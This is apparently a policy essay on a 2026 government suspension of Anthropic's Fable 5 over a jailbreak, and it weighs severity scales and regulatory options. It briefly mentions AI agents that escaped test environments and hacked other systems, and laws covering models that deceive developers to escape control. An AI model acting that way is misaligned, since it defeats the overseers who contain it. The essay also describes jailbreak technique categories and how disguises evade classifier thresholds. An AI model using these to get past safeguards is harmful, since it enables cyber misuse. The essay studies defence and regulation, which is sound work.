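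Accounts differ on what officials had asked for. WIRED reported in June that they demanded safeguards nobody could circumvent. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, described a narrower request. According to his account in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he declined. A source close to Anthropic disputes this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that officials gave no details and wanted the model offline within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

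A company can fix one bypass in weeks, but probably no company could meet the stricter demand. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof rules out demanding perfection, but it doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find, so it doesn't rule out demanding better guardrails than Fable had.

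On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organizations. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that it was unclear what the company had done to satisfy officials. The dispute also affected OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on Fable too, and users had it back the next day.

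By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognize Amazon's technique. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, while CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* puts the figure at 99.9%. If attempts were independent, a persistent attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success at a 99% block rate, and 693 at 99.9%.

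### How dangerous was the bypass?

Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. The officials believed it had exposed abilities that Anthropic meant to keep from the public. Sacks argued that it is hard to see a way to operate a cyberweapon as anything but serious.

The officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic had warned that these abilities were dangerous, and researchers had got past the barrier within three days of release. Nobody could work out in one afternoon how much further the method might reach. One official told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks.

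Anthropic replied that the outputs were ordinary. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over such narrow findings "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers.

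Much of this technical account comes from Anthropic, which ran the comparison with other models and supplied the research that Moussouris read. Amazon declined to discuss the details. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's view that other models could do the same work. But they also wrote that models of the Mythos class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, whereas Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the best independent evidence, a later test in July in which Fable's safeguards held. By then Fable had the new classifier, so the test is only weak evidence about the version that Amazon broke.

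The comparison also addresses only part of the officials' concern. It shows that these outputs gave attackers nothing new, but the same method might still have worked on harder flaws. A better experiment would apply Amazon's method to fresh code containing flaws that Mythos can find and Opus 4.8, a weaker Claude model, cannot. The officials were right to worry if Fable found those flaws, and Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor if Fable did no better than Opus.

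### The safety margin

Anthropic's defense of Fable depends on a distinction between what its classifiers block and what it considers dangerous. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a company's defenses by breaking in, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
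| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, block many |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs | Allow |

The *safety margin* is the set of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. It overlaps heavily with the low-risk category and includes some benign requests.

A developer might block some harmless requests so that the classifier also catches harmful ones in disguise. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 (clearly harmless) to 100 (clearly harmful), and only requests that should score above 70 could do real damage. A jailbreak disguises a request so that it scores 20 points too low. If the classifier blocks everything above 70, an attacker can disguise a request that should score 85, and the model will answer it. If the classifier blocks everything above 45, the disguise works only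 for requests that should score 65 or less, so the attacker can jailbreak the model but gets nothing dangerous from it. A universal jailbreak that took 60 points off every request would defeat either setting.

This protection inconveniences honest users, because the classifier now blocks any of their requests that score between 45 and 70. If 2% of a programming team's 5,000 daily requests fall in that range, Fable will send 100 of them to Opus 4.8 each day. Anthropic gave Fable a much larger margin than any earlier model. Security workers joked on launch day that they couldn't get Fable to do basic defensive tasks, and Resilient Cyber's author was switched to Opus while using Fable to look up research on jailbreaks. The new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests even more often. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a policy that it says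 has real downsides with customers.

A large margin also produces more reports of jailbreaks. In the example, a model that blocks above 70 answers a request that scores 50, and nobody calls this a failure. If the model blocks above 45, a researcher who gets the same answer by rewording the request has found a jailbreak. Anthropic describes Amazon's finding as a jailbreak of this kind. If governments punish any bypass, whatever it unblocks, a developer can reduce its risk of punishment by blocking less. A sensible rule therefore has to consider what an attacker gained.

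### The draft scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for measuring this, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A reviewer scores four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
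- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The reviewer adds up the scores and converts the total into a level. The reviewer can then raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick fix or the model has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, but cannot lower it.

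If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, even if it is famous, easy to use and works on everything. If a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws and only three are real, the gain is smaller because an attacker still needs an expert to pick them out. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technique that reveals nothing new can still score above zero if it substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires.

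Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that a vast number of programs used. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find it that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into computers all over the world, so the jailbreak would rate as severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

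Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 under this rule if Anthropic's account of it is right. Yet the finding led to a worldwide suspension and a stricter classifier.

### A baseline that moves

A jailbreak's capability gain shrinks as other tools improve, including other companies' models, so a developer may leave more jailbreaks alone over time. Given the lag of four to seven months that AISI found for open-weight models, a jailbreak rated severe in June could be rated zero by the following winter without anyone fixing it. Fable's classifiers depend on the same comparison, since they are supposed to block the search for a flaw only if other widely available models can't find it.

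Defenders of the scale can reply that the added harm is smaller. Suppose that criminals break into 100 hospitals a year, and that a jailbreak of one hosted model would raise this to 150. Fixing the jailbreak would prevent 50 break-ins. A year later, anyone can download a model that is just as good at hacking, and criminals break into 150 hospitals with or without the jailbreak. Fixing the jailbreak would then prevent none, and a stricter classifier would hinder the people trying to secure the hospitals. A score of zero is correct as a guide to what the developer should fix, but it doesn't show that hospitals are safe, because the score fell while break-ins rose.

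The reply is weaker when the other tools are hosted models that their developers could also fix. Suppose three companies' models give the same dangerous help once jailbroken, and nothing else does. Each company compares its model with the other two and finds that the jailbreak gives attackers no added capability. All three therefore leave the jailbreak alone, even though attackers would lose the help if all three fixed it. If the baseline includes models that anyone can jailbreak for $58, the least careful developer lowers the standard for everyone else.

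Unlike hosted models, scanners and open-weight models can't be withdrawn once they are released. The scale could count only such tools in the baseline, and treat a jailbreak that works on several hosted models as a single finding for all their developers to fix. This would keep the sensible result for Log4Shell without letting companies use each other's weaknesses as an excuse.

### Critics and rivals

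Anthropic modeled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber considers the draft a solid start but warns against repeating the mistakes people made with CVSS. A CVSS score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the affected computer. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that fixing flaws in order of CVSS score alone was no better than picking them at random. American federal agencies have stopped using these scores to set their repair deadlines.

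The CJS scale has a similar gap, because the same jailbreak does little harm in a customer service chatbot but could do a great deal in an agent that controls a company's servers. CVSS left each organization to account for such differences, and Resilient Cyber observes that most never did.

The scale also leaves out how much a fix would hinder legitimate users. A company that used the rating alone would treat two medium-rated jailbreaks alike, even if blocking one would inconvenience nobody and blocking the other would stop thousands of programmers from debugging their code.

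Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies writing the scale will use it to judge their own models. It would prefer the scale to be owned by an organization such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards and is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author helped found that project, so he is not neutral about who should own the scale, but the companies do have the conflict of interest he describes.

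In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies before release, so less well-connected researchers probably fare no better. A common severity scale would make such disputes easier to follow, but it would not settle them as long as the developer assigns the score.

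In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria are close to those in Anthropic's draft, so the approach seems to be gaining support among developers. A shared scale would make it less likely that each company invents its own, but the industry would still be writing it.

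### Who should set the threshold?

By McKenzie's reasoning, developers should make most of the decision, because they know how many honest customers each fix would turn away. They would also have to weigh that number against the severity score. This approach works less well when the losses fall on third parties, as they usually do in a cyberattack.

In Anderson's view, developers should not grade their own jailbreaks, because they gain from low scores. Security evaluation went wrong in the same way when vendors could choose and pay the laboratories that evaluated their products. The June dispute shows that outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military use of its models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop that the affair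 showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". An independent examiner would need published criteria and funding that didn't depend on its verdicts.

People who fear a catastrophe want a fixed threshold. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. A model that could help kill thousands of people would stay in the same category even if many rival models became as capable. A fixed threshold matters most in biology, which the CJS scale doesn't cover.

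Even on this view, a suspension must prevent more harm than it causes. In the earlier example of a 0.1% yearly chance of a trillion-dollar loss, removing the whole risk for 18 days would avoid about $49 million in expected harm. If losing Fable cost 200 million users more than 25 cents each, the suspension did more harm than it could be expected to prevent. A larger risk would reverse the result, as would evidence that the bypass reached further than Anthropic believes.

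Rescorla and others who would put the defense outside the model care less about the exact threshold than about what defenders do before attackers have the same abilities. Defenders could use the scale as a warning. When a severe jailbreak drops to CJS-0 because other tools have caught up, the developer may have nothing left to fix, but hospitals and power companies that haven't patched their systems are now exposed to attackers with those abilities.

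## Which rules could keep AI misuse from becoming an accepted loss?

A severity scale for jailbreaks changes little unless a developer loses something by ignoring a severe one. When American officials objected to Fable 5 in June 2026, they had no law on AI safeguards to enforce, so they used export controls. Legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed rules that would act earlier. The six measures below address different causes of tolerated losses, so one that works against mass fraud may do little about a biological attack.

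### The law in December 2026

Three American states regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. New York's governor insisted on an amendment, which became law in March 2026 and brought the act close to California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois passed a third law in July. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) gives the main differences:

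| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

All three laws require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but none sets a level that safeguards must reach. A large developer is one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. For such a company, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue.

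An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have allowed first-violation penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, the maximum would have been $20 million. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

Federal policy is mostly voluntary. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, developers can choose to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities,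 but it had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

Congress is considering several proposals but has not passed a law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which a safety group thought too weak. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a tougher plan under discussion in the Senate. That plan would require developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophes, let the government block unsafe ones, and override state AI laws.

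The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its supporters must start again.

### Liability backed by insurance

Much AI misuse harms third parties, so a developer saves little by preventing it. A liability law would let victims claim compensation from a developer that had not taken reasonable precautions. Compulsory insurance, which drivers and nuclear plant operators must already carry, would help cover losses larger than the developer could pay.

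In the earlier example, a company worth $50 billion had a model with a 0.1% yearly chance of contributing to $1 trillion of harm. The company spent $6 million a year on safeguards, leaving an expected harm of $141 million. Suppose that a law also makes it carry $200 billion of insurance, and that the insurer charges exactly the loss it expects, given the company's safeguards. If the company spends *z* million dollars on safeguards, its yearly cost in millions is:

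Cost = (50 + 200)/(1 + *z*) + *z*

The 50 is the company's own expected loss without safeguards, and the 200 is its premium without them. The company's best choice is now to spend about $15 million, which reduces the expected harm to $63 million. This is a large improvement, but a company able to pay the whole trillion would spend $31 million, about twice as much.

A developer would struggle to find an insurer for $200 billion. The largest breaches at single companies have probably used up only about $400 million of cover. A legislature could instead require a smaller policy and make all large developers contribute to a shared fund for losses above that amount, as American nuclear operators do. Even an insurer with $1 billion at stake would have good reason to inspect a developer's safeguards.

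*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's legislators gave up liability provisions in SB 53 to get the law passed. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, also cover AI systems.

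Liability is of little use to someone who loses $40,000 to a fake video and cannot find out which model made it. It works better when the product behind the harm is known, as with the Grok images, or when police seize the offender's computer. Rules that apply before the harm occurs will probably do more against untraceable fraud.

### A minimum standard for safeguards

In the earlier example of two competing providers, neither would adopt a $2 million check that stopped misuse, because the first to adopt it would lose customers to the other. A rule that requires the check from both removes this problem, much as Europe's authentication rule did for banks and online shops.

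FAR.AI has written one possible rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires that no known or easily discovered combination of common jailbreak techniques can reliably obtain help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Timm and colleagues list 67 techniques, including role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text, which a tester can combine in more than 100 million ways. They warn that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure.

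The standard calls for "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards", so a regulator would need to add a precise pass mark. It could, for example, fail a model if any of 1,000 random combinations works on more than three-quarters of the requests in any field. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed in July, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed.

No law requires such a test yet. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could begin by requiring it for the models they buy. In the two-provider example, the first provider to adopt the check loses $7 million a year. If every provider with the check had access to government contracts worth $8 million a year in profit, both would adopt it. But a developer that sells little to governments could ignore the requirement.

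A law would reach further. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers could use a test like FAR.AI's as part of that proof.

American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. FAR.AI's approach partly addresses this problem by specifying the attacks a model must resist and letting the developer choose the defense. FAR.AI also plans regular updates, and testers can combine attacks in new ways so that developers can't simply block the old combinations. Transparency alone has a mixed record so far, since California's transparency law had been in force for six months when FAR.AI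 found it could break Grok and Gemini for less than $300.

A very strict standard could drive a provider out of the market, as in Tsoy's model. FAR.AI's standard carries less of that risk because it relies on defenses that competing developers already use.

### Reports of incidents and losses

Someone has to count losses before anyone can manage them, and developers can easily get used to misuse that never appears in their accounts. Laws that make companies disclose data breaches are the obvious precedent for requiring developers to report misuse.

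The state laws on AI already require reports, but mainly of disasters. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 would fall below that threshold even if a single fraud had caused them all. The three million sexualized images that Grok made probably wouldn't count either. The laws do cover some smaller incidents, such as a theft of model weights that leads to an injury or a model that deceives its developer to escape control.

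A broader law could require developers to report every three months how many accounts they closed for each kind of misuse, how many conversations they examined, and any losses they knew of. Banks and police could record whether AI played a part in a fraud. Some reporting already happens by agreement. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* mentions a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly says Anthropic has agreed to notify the government of malicious activity. Anthropic has also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, but its promises do not bind its competitors.

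A developer that looks less carefully will report less misuse, but the most obvious neglect would show in the number of conversations it examined, and outside reviewers could check random samples. Researchers would also need figures for each company, but California and Illinois keep incident reports out of public records, and the states' yearly summaries will be anonymous. There is good reason to keep the details of a working jailbreak secret, but much less reason to withhold the number of accounts a company has closed.

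### Identity checks and other choke points

Attackers hide, and nobody has much reason to chase them. Card networks made progress against spammers who sold pills by fining the banks that processed the spammers' payments, and AI has similar choke points.

A law could require AI developers to check the identity of anyone who wants capabilities for exploit writing or other risky security work. Anthropic blocks such work until it can better verify who is asking. Identity checks would also help honest security testers, who could get capabilities that Anthropic's classifiers now block.

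Rules could also target resold access, since some of this autumn's attackers used hosted models through illegal resellers. An investigator could buy access from a reseller and send the model an unusual phrase. The developer could then search its records for the phrase to find the account, and ask the payment company who else was paying with the same card. Developers have an incentive to do this when resellers use stolen accounts, but resellers who pay full price are good customers, so a developer may need a legal duty to act against them.

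Cloud companies could also check customers who rent enough computing power to run a large open-weight model. SB 1047 would have placed duties on computing providers, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate only developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

Identity checks turn away some honest people, and some criminals will get past them with stolen documents. Suppose 100,000 people want to use a model's advanced hacking abilities, and 1,000 of them are criminals. If a check stops 80% of the criminals and makes 5% of the others give up, it stops 800 criminals and loses 4,950 honest users. That may be acceptable for a dangerous capability. But if the developer checked all 100 million of its users to stop the same 800 criminals, it would lose about five million honest users at the same dropout rate. A law should therefore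 require checks only for the riskiest capabilities.

### Testers with a right to publish

Buyers can't easily judge an AI model's safeguards, and a developer's own staff may come to accept a danger they see every day. Outside testers with good access can help with both problems, especially if the developer can't suppress what they find. Banks have long had resident examiners, who work inside the bank but answer to its regulator.

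Anthropic made this comparison in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), when it gave six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

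These rights depend on contracts, and other developers don't have to offer them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) called for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices. CSIS found that legislators added an audit requirement to both SB 53 and the RAISE Act but removed it before the final versions. Illinois kept an audit requirement, and from 2028 large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are following their own published plans. They must also publish a redacted report.

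The White House has also endorsed audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes an agreement that Trump and technology executives signed in September. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord is voluntary and, in Trump's words, "morally binding", so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

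A company that hires its own auditor may choose a lenient one, as vendors did under the Common Criteria. An agency could prevent this by assigning the auditor and charging the developer. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running its law and could fund audits the same way. The auditor should also test the safeguards directly, because the plan a developer follows may itself be weak.

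### Power to restrict a model

If an AI model could help cause harm far greater than its developer could pay for, a government may want to stop its release. Aviation regulators can similarly ground an aircraft model they consider unsafe.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so it would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

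According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Those cases are about AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems, so they may not show how the Commission would treat a jailbreak.

American governments have no comparable general power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. The amended law instead emphasizes transparency, following California. The Senate draft would let the federal government block models and let companies challenge its decisions in court.

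The Fable dispute is a good reason to worry about such a power, because officials acted on evidence that outsiders could not examine. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to every leading developer, although it would also benefit if its competitors faced the same restrictions.

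These arguments support limiting the power more than eliminating it, because without clear rules officials may improvise again. A law could require published criteria and make an emergency order expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Under such a law, officials would have had to defend the Fable order in court by June 26, four days before they lifted it.

### Models beyond the rules' reach

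Open-weight models weaken all six measures, because nobody can recall the copies people already have. Some of their developers are in China, where an American court order may have little effect. The thresholds in the state laws also leave out smaller developers and capable models trained with less computing power. CSIS points out that the European Union's rules have a lower threshold and let regulators designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

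Strict rules for hosted models could push honest users toward open-weight ones. A programmer whose harmless requests keep getting blocked may download a model that never refuses. This competition limits how much inconvenience a regulator can impose before customers leave.

The rules would still have some use. If a developer is within their jurisdiction, governments can test its open-weight model before release and ask it to leave dangerous material out of the training data. They can also regulate companies that run open-weight models for paying customers. Where they can do neither, safeguards on the best hosted models still give defenders some time, so any new rules should come with money for repairs at hospitals and small businesses.

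### When competitors agree on standards

Developers could agree on stronger safeguards without waiting for a law. But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, because companies can use such agreements to raise prices or offer customers less.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

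Courts might look closely at a safety agreement between the two providers in the example. If both adopt the check, both earn more, but honest users who dislike it can no longer switch to a provider without it. A court would normally weigh that loss against the benefits of a safety standard. It would be much more suspicious of an agreement to release fewer or less capable models, since customers would directly lose products they wanted.

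Companies face less antitrust risk if each decides separately to adopt a standard that an independent body has written, and less still if a law requires it. Sharing information about attacks is easier to defend than agreeing on what to sell. Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would extend that act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Sharing information about jailbreaks for biological weapons would probably need a separate provision.

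The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who responded to the business group opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which discussions are legally safe while leaving courts free to punish companies that use safety as an excuse to limit competition.

### What would each position support?

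McKenzie's argument supports reporting if developers count the honest requests they block as well as the misuse they miss. It is also compatible with a minimum standard that requires cheap defenses but not identity checks for everyone. It allows for liability where companies take risks with other people's money, which he concedes they sometimes do.

Anderson's theory most strongly supports liability, because liability makes the party that can prevent the harm pay for it. The theory also supports independent testing, as long as the developer doesn't choose the tester. A minimum standard would help developers that want better safeguards but fear losing customers.

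People who fear a catastrophe have most reason to want a power to restrict models, a demanding standard, and testers who can warn of danger before release. They would not rely on liability, since even compulsory insurance would cover only part of a trillion-dollar loss. Reports of past incidents would do little to reassure them, because the worst event may not have happened yet.

Rescorla doubts that skilled attackers can be stopped, which suggests focusing on choke points and on reports that warn defenders about new methods. Kapoor and Narayanan would spend more on resilience, but they could accept modest safeguards to gain time.

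| Measure | Cause it addresses | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and insurance | Losses fall on strangers or are more than the company can pay | Nuclear plant insurance | Victims often can't tell which model did the harm |
| Minimum standard | The first company to act loses customers | European payment authentication | Attacks change faster than rules |
| Reporting | Nobody knows how large the losses are | Data breach laws | Developers that look less find less |
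| Choke points | Attackers hide, and few people gain by chasing them | Fines on spammers' banks | Checks turn away honest users |
| Independent testing | Buyers can't judge safeguards, and staff get used to danger | Resident bank examiners | Developers may choose lenient testers |
| Power to restrict models | A catastrophe could cost far more than any developer can pay | Grounding unsafe aircraft | Officials may act on weak evidence |
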